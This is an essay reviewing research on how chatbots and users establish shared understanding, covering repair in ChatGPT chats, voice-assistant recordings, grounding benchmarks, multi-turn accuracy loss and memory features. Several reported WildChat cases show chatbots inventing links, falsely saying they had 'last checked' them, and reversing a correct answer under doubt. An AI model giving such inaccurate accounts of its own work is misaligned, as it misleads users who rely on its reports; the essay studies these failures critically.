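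Pütz and Esposito conclude that ChatGPT can take part in repair without understanding what the repair is about. It reuses the words of the correction, so whether its reply makes sense depends on the user's wording. They therefore consider even the good reply correct by accident.

The example doesn't support that much. The bad reply identified "the other thing" as the bottle, probably using the glass as a clue, and got only the event wrong. Pütz and Esposito also show only one reply to each version. Chatbots usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same message might have produced a better or worse reply on a second try. The test shows that GPT-3.5 was unreliable at this, but an unreliable ability and luck would both produce the same mixture of good and bad replies.

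It is also normal for the user to do the correcting. Someone whose question is misunderstood has to say so, because the other person doesn't know that anything is wrong. But people can also ask what a question means before they answer it, and ChatGPT didn't. In another test, the user wrote that Mandy is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, then asked how tall "Mandi" is. ChatGPT treated the spelling as a typing error. When the user did the same with Zara and "Sara", it treated them as two people and said there was no information about Sara. Both answers are defensible, and some people would also have answered without asking. It would take controlled tests to find out whether models ask less often than people do.

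The last example involves a wrong fact instead of a misunderstanding. A user asked ChatGPT whether 9791 is a prime number. ChatGPT said no, because 97 times 101 is 9797, which is true but irrelevant. The number is prime. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", ChatGPT apologised and said that it was prime. The user then asked whether it was now sure, and ChatGPT went back to its first answer, citing the same multiplication.

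People often say "Are you sure?" to hint that an answer is wrong, so it isn't strange that the model changed its answer the first time. The second change is harder to justify, since the user had only expressed more doubt. The right answer was among the three replies, but only someone who already knew it or checked the multiplication could have recognized it.

### Holding a chatbot to account

Erdal looked for similar trouble among real users in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website between April 2023 and April 2024. Erdal searched the English conversations for cases in which a user points out a mistake and then, after the chatbot's next reply, makes clear that the problem is still there. The search found 24 conversations, and the thesis analyses six of them.

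In one recording, a user asks for a paragraph about a Canadian court case, Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec. The real Nancy B. was a patient who won the right to have doctors disconnect her respirator. The chatbot wrote that doctors had sterilised her without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got much the same paragraph, and left. Half a minute later, the user started a new conversation and asked again. This time the chatbot described Nancy B. as a 17-year-old with cancer whose parents, as Jehovah's Witnesses, refused to let her have blood transfusions.

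The user objected that the case was about the right to withdraw medical care. The chatbot apologised, agreed, and wrote that Nancy B. was in a persistent vegetative state and that her husband wanted to let her die. The user replied, "no she chose to withdraw care herself". The chatbot thanked the user, said this was correct, and then wrote that Nancy B. was in a coma and could not make her own medical decisions.

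The user's correction was short because the user left the chatbot to infer the rest. Anyone who accepts that Nancy B. made the choice herself should also see that she can't have been in a coma. The chatbot accepted the correction but still described her as being in a coma, so the user pasted in 175 words from a published account of the case. The chatbot paraphrased them accurately.

When the user later asked for a paragraph on the moral issues, the chatbot wrote that Nancy B.'s parents had disagreed with her decision. The pasted text said that her family had come to accept it, but the chatbot's own earlier replies had mentioned parents who wanted her kept alive. This looks like the errors that Huang and colleagues found GPT-5.2 carrying over from its earlier replies. This time the user didn't argue, but asked for a version without the family and said thanks.

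The chatbot's replies changed with what the user wrote, but the chatbot mostly contributed the prose. The user had to notice every mistake, decide which ones mattered, and eventually supply the facts.

Another user tried to make the chatbot do more. They quoted some lines from a hymn, and the chatbot gave the wrong title. The user wrote "thats not the right song" without saying which song it was. The chatbot apologised and gave another wrong title, then a third after the user wrote "thats wrong". Erdal points out that people who correct someone normally include the right answer, so that the other person can accept or dispute it. Withholding the answer treats the other person as someone who ought to know better.

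Eventually the user typed in capitals that the hymn was "Babylon is Fallen", and the chatbot denied it. After an argument about where the hymn came from, the user asked for the lyrics, apparently as a test, and rejected two wrong versions. The chatbot asked the user for the correct words only after that, and it had guessed all three times it could have asked about the title.

Users also asked the chatbot to explain its mistakes, as they might ask a person. One user wanted a link to drivers for an Acer laptop and got three dead links in a row. The user wrote "I think that link is wrong" after the first, said the second was wrong too, and complained after the third, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The chatbot apologised and said the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked any of the links.

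In one case, a user wanted links to download the programming language Python onto an iPad. None of the links worked, and the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot answered, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user, who replied, "Dick move dude".

Erdal calls this performative accountability. The replies are phrased as explanations and tend to follow the user's lead, but the model has no memory of why it produced the earlier text. In the exchange about tonight's guests, "I've no idea" changes what A's question counts as, and A is in a position to know. The chatbot's confession likewise changed what the dead links counted as, from mistakes to a trick, but the chatbot had no such knowledge to report. The user had begun by telling it to play a character who makes up answers, so the confession was partly true, but not for the reason the user supposed.

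Newer models that write out their reasoning have something closer to a record they could consult when a user asks for an explanation, unless the software has already removed that text.

The replies don't always go along with the user. After a chatbot gave the wrong number for an asteroid called Perdix, the user asked, "did you hallucinate?" The chatbot said it hadn't, and they argued about the word for several turns. When the user returned to the topic, they included the correct number in brackets. It was already in the conversation, but the user evidently no longer trusted the chatbot to use it.

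### Keeping talk away from a voice assistant

People who type can decide what to send, but a voice assistant may respond to anything its microphone picks up, and people have to deal with that whenever they speak. Rudaz and colleagues studied this in eleven recordings of French speakers using ChatGPT's advanced voice mode at home in Brittany in 2025, two of which they analyse closely.

In one recording, a woman referred to as Emma holds her phone over a newspaper so that ChatGPT can read it to her. Macular degeneration has destroyed her central vision, and she has never used a voice assistant before. She wants to hear the whole article. ChatGPT says it will read the text, and Emma says "okai". It gets as far as "chers citoy-", the start of "chers citoyens" ("dear citizens"), and stops.

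The same thing happened five times, after "oui", "d'accord", "okai", "tout à fait" and "voilà". Like "mm-hm", these words invite the other person to keep talking, but they made ChatGPT stop, probably because its software treated each one as a complete turn. After the fifth time, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, as people do when they have just said the wrong thing. She used no more of these words in the remaining several minutes, and ChatGPT did not break off again.

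The language model seems to have been only part of the problem. It answered Emma's first "oui" with "exactement!", as if she had made a claim. But after "okai" it went on reading without comment, and after "voilà" it said "je continue" and continued, which suits a word that only means "go ahead". By the time the model responded, the software that controls when it speaks had already cut it off, so the interruptions are evidence about that software rather than the model.

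In the other recording, a man called Cédric is learning a card game from ChatGPT. Two people at the table, Guillaume and Adrien, know the game better. Adrien is Rudaz, who was studying how older people use voice assistants. When Cédric asks ChatGPT how many cards each player gets, Guillaume holds up three fingers and mouths "trois". Cédric asks ChatGPT again, and it says players generally start with ten. Adrien quietly asks Guillaume, "ten cards?" Guillaume holds up three fingers again and shakes his head.

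Cédric then says into the phone that his friend would prefer to play with three cards each. ChatGPT replies that three is perfect to start with, and Adrien smiles and laughs under his breath.

Rudaz and colleagues call these whispers and gestures "aside sequences". People often talk privately in company, but they usually let the others see it. Cédric's companions kept their voices low enough that the phone wouldn't respond. They didn't try to hide their gestures from its camera, apparently because gestures didn't trigger a response.

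As the three people saw it, ChatGPT had got the rules wrong, Guillaume had corrected it, and its approval of three cards was funny because it had just recommended ten. But in the input ChatGPT received, a user had asked about the rules and then mentioned a friend's preference. Its reply was reasonable given that input, and a far better model might have produced a similar one.

The card players and the user who asked about Nancy B. both used their own view of the situation to decide what the model received. The user added text until the chatbot had what it needed, while the card players kept most of their conversation out.

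Leaving a machine out of a conversation can take more work when it hears better. Rudaz and colleagues also had a hundred recordings from 2022 of museum visitors with Pepper, a robot that followed scripted rules and had trouble picking up speech. Visitors had to lean towards Pepper to be heard, so they could often leave it out by not leaning. The card players had to mouth words and whisper. The researchers don't claim that newer assistants always require more effort, since a museum visit and a card game differ in other ways too.

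### Partner or document?

Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, analysed video recordings of people using ChatGPT. They found that the same people treated it sometimes as a live, human-like participant and sometimes as a static document that stays where they left it. How they treated it depended on how they fitted it into the timing of what they were doing.

This helps explain another part of the Nancy B. log. Eleven hours after saying thanks, the user returned to the same conversation and asked for a summary of the case, without a greeting or any mention of the gap. That would be odd with a person, but people return to files this way. Erdal thinks the user knew that the chatbot's replies depended on the text already in the conversation and didn't want to enter the facts again. The user's earlier decision to start afresh after two bad paragraphs also fits this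 explanation, although the log can't rule out that the user simply found the page still open.

A model may have difficulty telling when a user has changed from talking with it to consulting it, because the input may not show the change. Unless the software adds the time to the input, the sequence of tokens is the same whether the next message arrives after ten seconds or eleven hours.

How people treat a system can also affect how well it works. In *Localizing the Political Power of Technological Objects*, Klowait summarises a 2024 study in which he and his colleagues designed a conversational AI to explain things while monitoring what the user seemed to have understood. It worked well only when people treated it as a partner in building the explanation. Whether they did depended partly on the interface's layout and on their assumptions about the system. Klowait takes this as evidence that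 nobody can infer the effect of such a system from its design.

This might happen because a person who reads an explanation in silence and moves on gives the system nothing to respond to. But cause and effect could also be reversed, since people have more reason to keep responding to a system whose explanations are helping them.

Emma's "oui" and "d'accord" showed how she was following the reading, but she learned to leave them out. This adds to the difficulty for designers, because an assistant that trains its users to listen in silence loses evidence it would need to detect when they are lost.

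For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected chats between a language model and people who weren't experts. She found that these users struggled to understand what the model could do. Their strategies included rephrasing their questions, quizzing the model, and checking whether it could do something before asking for it. They tended to treat it as human-like, and often seemed to expect it to share knowledge that it didn't have.

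Some of the questions Okada collected depended on the time or place. A person who asks someone in the same town what is open tonight can leave out the date and the town. A chatbot can't fill these in if it doesn't have them, and the user may not realise they are missing. Okada blames the design of these products for much of the confusion and argues that it encourages unwarranted trust. The user who went back to the Nancy B. conversation seems to have understood the system much better, so the difficulty probably varies a good deal with experience.

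### When do users stop doing their part?

In these recordings, people usually gave up one piece of the work at a time. Emma stopped acknowledging what she heard but went on listening. The user with the laptop gave up on the links but continued for another thirty turns on other topics. The user who asked about Nancy B. stopped correcting the chatbot's claims about the family and had it leave them out.

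People did the same with older machines. Erdal describes a study by Stommel and colleagues in which the Pepper robot interviewed older people about their health. One person answered "ten", which the robot recorded as "naught". When the robot repeated the question, the person said "nine". The robot accepted this slightly wrong answer and continued the interview.

In one of Erdal's cases, a user left altogether after a longer series of failures. The user asked for ancient Greek texts about the laurels given to Olympic athletes, and the chatbot listed ten. One was a passage by the travel writer Pausanias, with a quotation about crowns of wild olive, but the link led to a description of the sculptures on a temple. When the user said the line wasn't there, the chatbot apologised, linked to the same passage, and lengthened the quotation. The user then asked for the full text of the section, which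 was already available on the website. The chatbot lengthened the quotation again, and the user never replied.

Erdal reads the last request as a test that the chatbot failed. On this reading, the user treated the machine as competent until several attempts at repair had failed, much as Garfinkel expected people to do with ELIZA. The log fits that reading, but it doesn't record why the user stopped typing. The user didn't complain or say goodbye, and perhaps saw no need to, since people usually owe an explanation for walking out on someone mid-conversation but not for closing a browser tab.

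Erdal searched for users who objected at least twice, which also excludes anyone who left after the first mistake or never noticed one. Unnoticed mistakes are a problem for conversation analysis in general, because it identifies trouble by looking at what people treat as trouble. Erdal mentions a report on closing eight schools in Tromsø, Norway, that cited eleven nonexistent sources. The people who wrote it had relied on ChatGPT, and their chats may have shown no sign of a problem.

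## How well do language models establish shared understanding?

Researchers have measured how often language models check what someone means and whether they check less than people would, neither of which recordings can show. They mostly use the terms "common ground" and "grounding", which come from philosophy and psychology.

### Common ground and grounding

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation take for granted together. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account, it rules out some ways the world might be, and each statement the participants accept rules out more. If B says that Sam is coming and A accepts it, both stop considering the possibility that Sam won't come. *AI and World Models* (2026), which cites Stalnaker, treats common ground as something each person represents in their own mind.

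Grounding means establishing something as common ground. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave the standard account in 1991. As *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises it, what someone says becomes common ground only once there is enough evidence that the parties understand and accept it. According to *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people ordinarily look for an acknowledgement, a relevant next turn or continued attention as evidence. The understanding only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. If A wants to know how many chairs to put out, A doesn't need to know which Priya B means.

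Common ground is what people presuppose or believe, and grounding is how they make sure that their beliefs match. Achieved context differs from both because ethnomethodologists describe what people visibly do, without assuming that matching beliefs lie behind it.

The two approaches often use the same evidence, since in either theory B's "Who?" shows A how B understood the question. They differ more clearly when A and B mean different things by "tonight" and never notice. For Stalnaker, A and B wrongly think they presuppose the same thing. For an ethnomethodologist, they understand each other as long as neither has reason to object. Clark and Brennan are somewhere in between, because they require only that A and B understand each other well enough to continue.

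### How often do models check?

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions for clarifying questions, messages that only acknowledge, and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood.

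The model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9 per cent of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8 per cent. People asked for clarification in 3.1 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

A model could reach the human rate by asking at random, so the researchers also measured whether the model and the person asked at the same points. They used Cohen's kappa:

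κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the two agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. For follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations, the rates above imply chance agreement on about 67 per cent of turns, and the kappa of 0.12 corresponds to actual agreement on about 71 per cent. For clarifying questions, kappa was practically zero. Kappa between people averaged only about 0.38, so there is often more than one reasonable moment to ask.

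The same study's result about training is more lasting than its findings on GPT-3.5, which is obsolete. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then with preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the higher-rated of two answers. The first stage had no consistent effect on agreement with people. During the second, agreement fell for all three acts as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. The preference data discouraged questions, since 18.4 per cent of the rejected answers contained one, compared with 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers.

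Preference training made some acts rarer, but the finished Mistral model produced more acknowledgments than before, though their placement matched people's less closely. The architecture stayed the same, so at least some of the gap comes from training.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. Its follow-up questions rose to 42 per cent of messages, 1.5 times the rate among people, and it still didn't ask its few clarifying questions at the points where people asked theirs.

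*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares real chats from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. It reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask follow-up questions.

The first figure is easy to misread because it compares chatbots with their own users. The users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and the chatbots in 2 per cent, but people playing the assistant also asked in only 2 per cent. People don't ask each other for clarification very often either. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a study of transcribed British English in which about 3.5 per cent of turns led to a clarification request.

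Users' corrections are better evidence of a problem. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3 per cent when a person played the assistant. Chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for people in the same role. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the collections of conversations make direct comparison difficult. But if users have to correct chatbots six times as often as human assistants, chatbots probably need to ask questions more often than people do.

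They also found that trouble tends to continue. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn dealt with a failure was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if the user's previous turn had also dealt with one. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but some requests are also harder than others and would produce trouble at every turn.

The researchers then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages, selected using a model that predicts what the user will do after the chatbot's reply. If the user is likely to correct the reply, for example, the chatbot should ask for clarification first. The commercial and open models they tested averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The models answered directly almost every time. They responded correctly to 96 per cent of the messages that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question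 for only 2 per cent of the rest.

It is debatable whether some of the messages needed clarification. For example, many people would reasonably start answering "What causes tailbone pain?" by listing some causes. The model that selected the messages was also only modestly better than chance at predicting what users would do. The low scores show that these chatbots hardly ever asked for clarification, but asking may not have been better each time.

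### The same information in one turn or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the task the same but varied how the information arrived. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. They split the problem into pieces, starting with the question of how long Jay needs to get ready. If a model receives the 20 and the 60 before the melting rate, three hours is a sensible answer, but the model has to change it to five when the last piece arrives.

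Researchers split 600 instructions into pieces and reworded them. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39 per cent lower when they received one piece per turn than when they received the original instruction. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1 per cent of the original score, so splitting and rewording the instructions explains very little of the loss.

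The researchers also tried repeating earlier information with two OpenAI models, on four of the tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

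By the last turn, the context window contains nearly the same information about the task in every row, but how the information got there still affects the result. Repeating everything in a final message recovered only about half of GPT-4o's loss. Even with the full list in that message, the model scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. The earlier conversation, including the model's own replies, made the result worse. The causal mask is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower score, because the model processes the repeated pieces after everything else.

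Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers. In the exchange about tonight's guests, B also answers too early but drops the wrong reading when A says "I've no idea".

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no such loss when the researchers asked them to translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time. The models could translate the new sentences without changing what they had already translated. The loss seems to occur when a new piece changes the whole answer.

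The models could often do the harder tasks too. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's best and worst runs. The best runs were only 16 per cent worse when the information came in pieces, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of tokens still left a gap of around 30 points. These results are poor evidence that transformers can't combine information from several turns, since the same model often succeeded on one run and failed on another.

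GPT-4o-mini played the users in these conversations. It had the whole instruction and chose which piece to reveal next, for example to answer a question from the model. Laban and colleagues think this setup understates the real problem, because their simulated users always supplied everything necessary and never changed their minds. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit for its best answer at any turn, according to the later conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026).

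But the simulated users were meant to pass on pieces of an instruction, not to point out mistakes. A real person who got "three hours" might reply "No, you've forgotten that they melt", which would tell the model what to reconsider. The study also compares models with themselves, so it doesn't show how well a person would do with the same pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss occurs because the model and the user fail to agree on what the user wants, not because the model lacks the ability to do the task. The paper reports that a method based on this idea considerably reduces the loss.

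### Have newer models improved?

Newer models have improved, but not by much on average. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found that the average loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

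In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised programs over eight turns as the requirements changed. Depending on the model, between 40 and 73 per cent of the programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

*TurnWise* (2026) compared each model's replies late in a conversation with its own replies to single messages, and found that GPT-5 Chat still did worse over several turns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the second. GPT-4o's fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, but GPT-5 scored higher on both answers. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so these drops are a less clear sign of trouble with conversation than the loss in Laban's test, where the task stays the same.

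GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results may not hold for the newest models. The loss may also be avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the experiment with systems that look up documents before answering. Most of them got worse when the question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Some systems did worse as soon as the question was turned into conversational clues, even when the clues all came in one turn. Others found the right documents but failed to use them as the conversation went on.

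### Training models to ask

If preference training discourages questions because it rates one reply at a time, it might help to rate the conversation that follows. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average result:

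MR(m) = E[R(conversation | g)]

Here m is the reply, g is the user's goal and E is the average over the simulated continuations. R goes up if the conversation achieves the goal and if another language model judges it engaging, and goes down as the conversation gets longer. A question earns little reward by itself because it doesn't complete the task, but it can earn a high reward if the user's answer leads to a better result two turns later.

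The trained model did better than the original in simulated conversations, even when the original was told to ask questions. Task performance improved by 18.5 per cent on average, but from a low starting point. On difficult mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Users of the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the original and took 10.4 per cent less time. One user said the trained model made you think of new things, and another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

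The researchers then tested whether a version trained only on programming would ask sensible questions about ordinary texts. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it also failed to answer directly on 28 per cent of the clear questions, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o. The trained model was better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it also asked more often overall.

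Later work has tried to make the training more selective. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes information from a question, lists what is missing, and rewards the model for asking about those items. It also trains on conversations in which the user makes a misleading claim that the model should correct.

In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a version of the open model Qwen mostly learned when to ask for clarification, but learned much less about how to use the reply. It correctly decided whether to ask or answer 94 per cent of the time, but its final answer was right only 35 per cent of the time. For ambiguous questions, those figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

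### What would a good score show?

A high score on Laban's test would show that a model can change its answer as information arrives and stop relying on an earlier mistake. If the model also asked well-timed questions in real chats, the two results would be strong evidence against the claim that present systems are poor at establishing shared understanding. The model would also meet much of Clark and Brennan's standard, since it would seek evidence of understanding and act on it.

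Counting grounding acts alone would show much less. Saying "I understand" only claims understanding, while B's list of names displays it. Shaikh and colleagues studied real chats and found that chatbots acknowledged too much, which the researchers think gives users a false sense of being understood. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises a similar concern that clarifying questions may make people feel understood and therefore less likely to check the answer. Even random answers made some of Garfinkel's students feel understood.

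An ethnomethodologist could also object to how most of these tests set up the conversation. The simulated user has the complete instruction before the first turn, and the model succeeds if it recovers that instruction. This is closer to Stalnaker's picture, in which information moves into common ground, than to Garfinkel's. In many conversations, people work out what they want partly by talking about it. The writing study gets closer to this, because its designers wanted participants to start with only a rough idea of what to write. But they measured ratings and time, so we would need to read the conversations to see whether talking to the model changed that idea.

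If models did well there too, ethnomethodologists might find that success harder to dismiss than Stalnaker's followers would. Someone who thinks common ground consists of beliefs can accept that a model makes all the right moves and still deny that it believes anything. Ethnomethodologists can't easily use that argument, because they don't look for beliefs behind what people visibly do.

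## Do longer windows, retrieval and memory close the gap?

On Monday, Ruth is hurrying to catch a train when she asks a chatbot what her pension will be worth and adds, "keep it short." The chatbot's memory feature saves a note that Ruth prefers short answers. On Friday evening, when she has plenty of time, she asks it to explain carefully what would happen if she retired early, and it replies in three sentences because of the note.

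Ruth is invented, and a good chatbot might well avoid this mistake, but her case shows how extra information can do harm. On Friday the chatbot gave her a worse answer because it had information about her that a chatbot without a memory would have lacked.

Longer windows, retrieval and memory give a model more text to condition on. To judge whether they bring it closer to what people do with context, we also need to ask who or what decides that an item is relevant now, and whether the user can see and dispute that decision.

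### Longer windows

Several leading models now have windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's flagship model, of which 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million tokens for a model released in September 2026. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million would be about 2,500 pages, far more than a week of ordinary chat.

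If Ruth had used the same chat all week, the window could have held both Friday's request and everything she wrote on Monday, including any mention of the train. Nobody would have had to decide on Monday what was worth keeping. The model could have inferred from her own words that she was no longer in a hurry.

But a model doesn't always make good use of what is in its window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, a problem engineers call context rot, though its page gives no figures. Published tests suggest that performance depends on the position and wording of the relevant passage as well as the length of the text around it.

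*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that the models of the time made the best use of information at the beginning or end of the input. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with the answer in the middle of a set of documents than with no documents. *NoLiMa* (2025) tested whether models could find a sentence in a long text when the question shared no important words with it. In one example, the sentence was that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question was which character had been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent on short texts to 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores.

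Those models are old now, and newer ones handle much longer inputs. Anthropic's German announcement *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6 und Sonnet* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent on MRCR v2. This test requires a model to find one of several very similar passages in a long conversation and reproduce it. The figure is the company's own, and it isn't comparable with the NoLiMa results because the tasks differ.

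A model with a perfect score on MRCR could still fail to answer Ruth well. An MRCR prompt specifies which passage to find, whereas Ruth's request on Friday doesn't mention Monday. The model has to connect "keep it short" with the train and recognise that the instruction has lapsed. This is closer to the NoLiMa question about Dresden, since it depends on an unstated inference.

Developers also have a financial reason not to fill the window. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but doubles the rate for the whole request once the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. An input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, and one of 300,000 costs $6. Cached input costs a tenth as much, which makes long chats cheaper, but developers still pay for every turn and have to consider what to leave out.

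According to Anthropic's announcement, a million-token window preserves the whole conversation, and developers no longer need the summaries that used to lose details. The company's documentation still recommends automatic summaries of earlier turns for conversations that regularly approach the limit. Both can be right, because some conversations are longer than any current window, especially when a model works on a task for hours. The documentation also says that chat interfaces may use a rolling window that drops the oldest messages first.

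So Ruth can't tell by scrolling up to Monday whether the model still has Monday's messages. Android Authority reported complaints that the chat version of Google's Gemini seemed to have a smaller window than Google advertised for the model, and wrote that the company could be far more transparent about the difference. Anthropic's software adds a running count of the space used, such as 35,000 tokens out of a million, to the input of some Claude models. Ruth could use a similar count to tell when the start of her conversation was about to disappear, though it wouldn't show her which parts had influenced an answer.

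### Retrieval

Retrieval gives a model access to far more text than fits in its window. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the stored text into chunks, often of a few hundred tokens each. A separate model then turns each chunk into a vector called an embedding. Its training has taught it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model turns that into a vector too, and the software compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

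cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector, d is the chunk's vector, q · d is their dot product, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a chunk at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The software puts the highest-scoring chunks into the window next to the question, and the language model conditions on all of it.

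Suppose the store contains Ruth's old chats. Her question about early retirement would probably bring up Monday's conversation, since both are about her pension. But if the software had split that conversation just after she mentioned the train, "keep it short" would be in the next chunk. The search might return only that chunk, giving the model the instruction without the reason for it. Designers can reduce this problem by making chunks overlap, but they still choose the chunk size and overlap before they know what Ruth will ask.

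A search can also work perfectly and still be unhelpful, because text that is similar to a question isn't always relevant to what the speaker is doing. If A says, "Do you know who's coming tonight?", a search would find the guest list, and a model given that list would probably be more likely to answer "Sam and Priya" straight away. But A may be about to announce who's coming, and the search can't find that out because no document contains it.

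This applies less when the model writes its own searches. It could reply "Who?" first and look up the guest list only after A says "I've no idea." Relevance would then depend partly on how the conversation had gone, although the model could still find only what the software had stored. Finding the right text doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, as the document-search experiment with split questions showed.

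Retrieval can be fairly easy to check when the system lists the passages it found, because the user can open them and point out any that are out of date. Passages that the search missed are harder to spot. If the remark about the train never reaches the model, Ruth can't tell from the list of sources that it is missing.

### Memory

Memory features add a step in which software selects what to record. Typically, a language model reads the conversation and rewrites what may be useful later as short notes. The software stores the notes, sometimes after merging them with older ones. In later conversations, it adds them to the window, either every time or when a search selects them.

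In Ruth's case, most of the damage happens when her request is rewritten as a note. On Monday, "it" in "keep it short" meant the answer she was about to get. The note says that Ruth prefers short answers and leaves out the date and the train, so a one-time request is recorded as a fact about her. Saving the note on Monday also means deciding that her request will matter later, before she has made any later request.

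A longer note could help. "On Monday, in a hurry, asked for a short answer about her pension" takes only a few more tokens and gives the model a reason to ignore the note on Friday. But the software that writes the note can't know which circumstances will matter later. It could also record that Ruth was on her phone, that she had already asked two questions, or that she had just had bad news. As conversation analysts point out, the list of possibly relevant circumstances is endless, so no way of writing notes will always keep the right ones, though some will be much better than others.

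*LongMemEval* (2024) tests long-term memory in chat assistants with 500 questions about long chat histories. The assistants and long-window models in the study were about 30 per cent less accurate when they had to remember information across many sessions. Storing whole exchanges generally led to better answers than storing facts extracted from them, because the extraction lost details. Extracted facts helped with questions that combined information from several conversations. The systems are two years old, so the size of the drop in accuracy is probably out of date, but the trade-off between detail and convenience is likely to remain.

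The test covers five abilities: finding a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about dates, noticing that newer information has replaced older information, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. It doesn't cover recognising that a remembered preference doesn't apply today. Ruth's case isn't one of newer information replacing older information, because she hasn't changed her mind and may want short answers again the next time she is running for a train.

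In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on past chats as well as a list of saved notes. The following month, the programmer Simon Willison uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", a place he had mentioned in other chats. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), he explained how he got the model to copy out the summary it had received about him, and objected that he could no longer control what went into the context of a request.

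The sign did no harm, and Willison could see at once that something had come from another conversation. Ruth would find it harder to tell why an answer was short. The cause might be Monday's note, the company's instructions or the model's usual style. If she says "longer, please", the model will probably write more in that conversation, but whether the note changes depends on the software. If the software replaces it with a note that she prefers long answers, the answers she gets at the station next Monday will be too long.

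A good model might also avoid the mistake by giving "explain carefully" more weight than the note, since the note is only one of the things that affect the answer. A system with a capable model and a poor memory could therefore do better than one with a weaker model and a detailed memory.

### Remembering too much or too little

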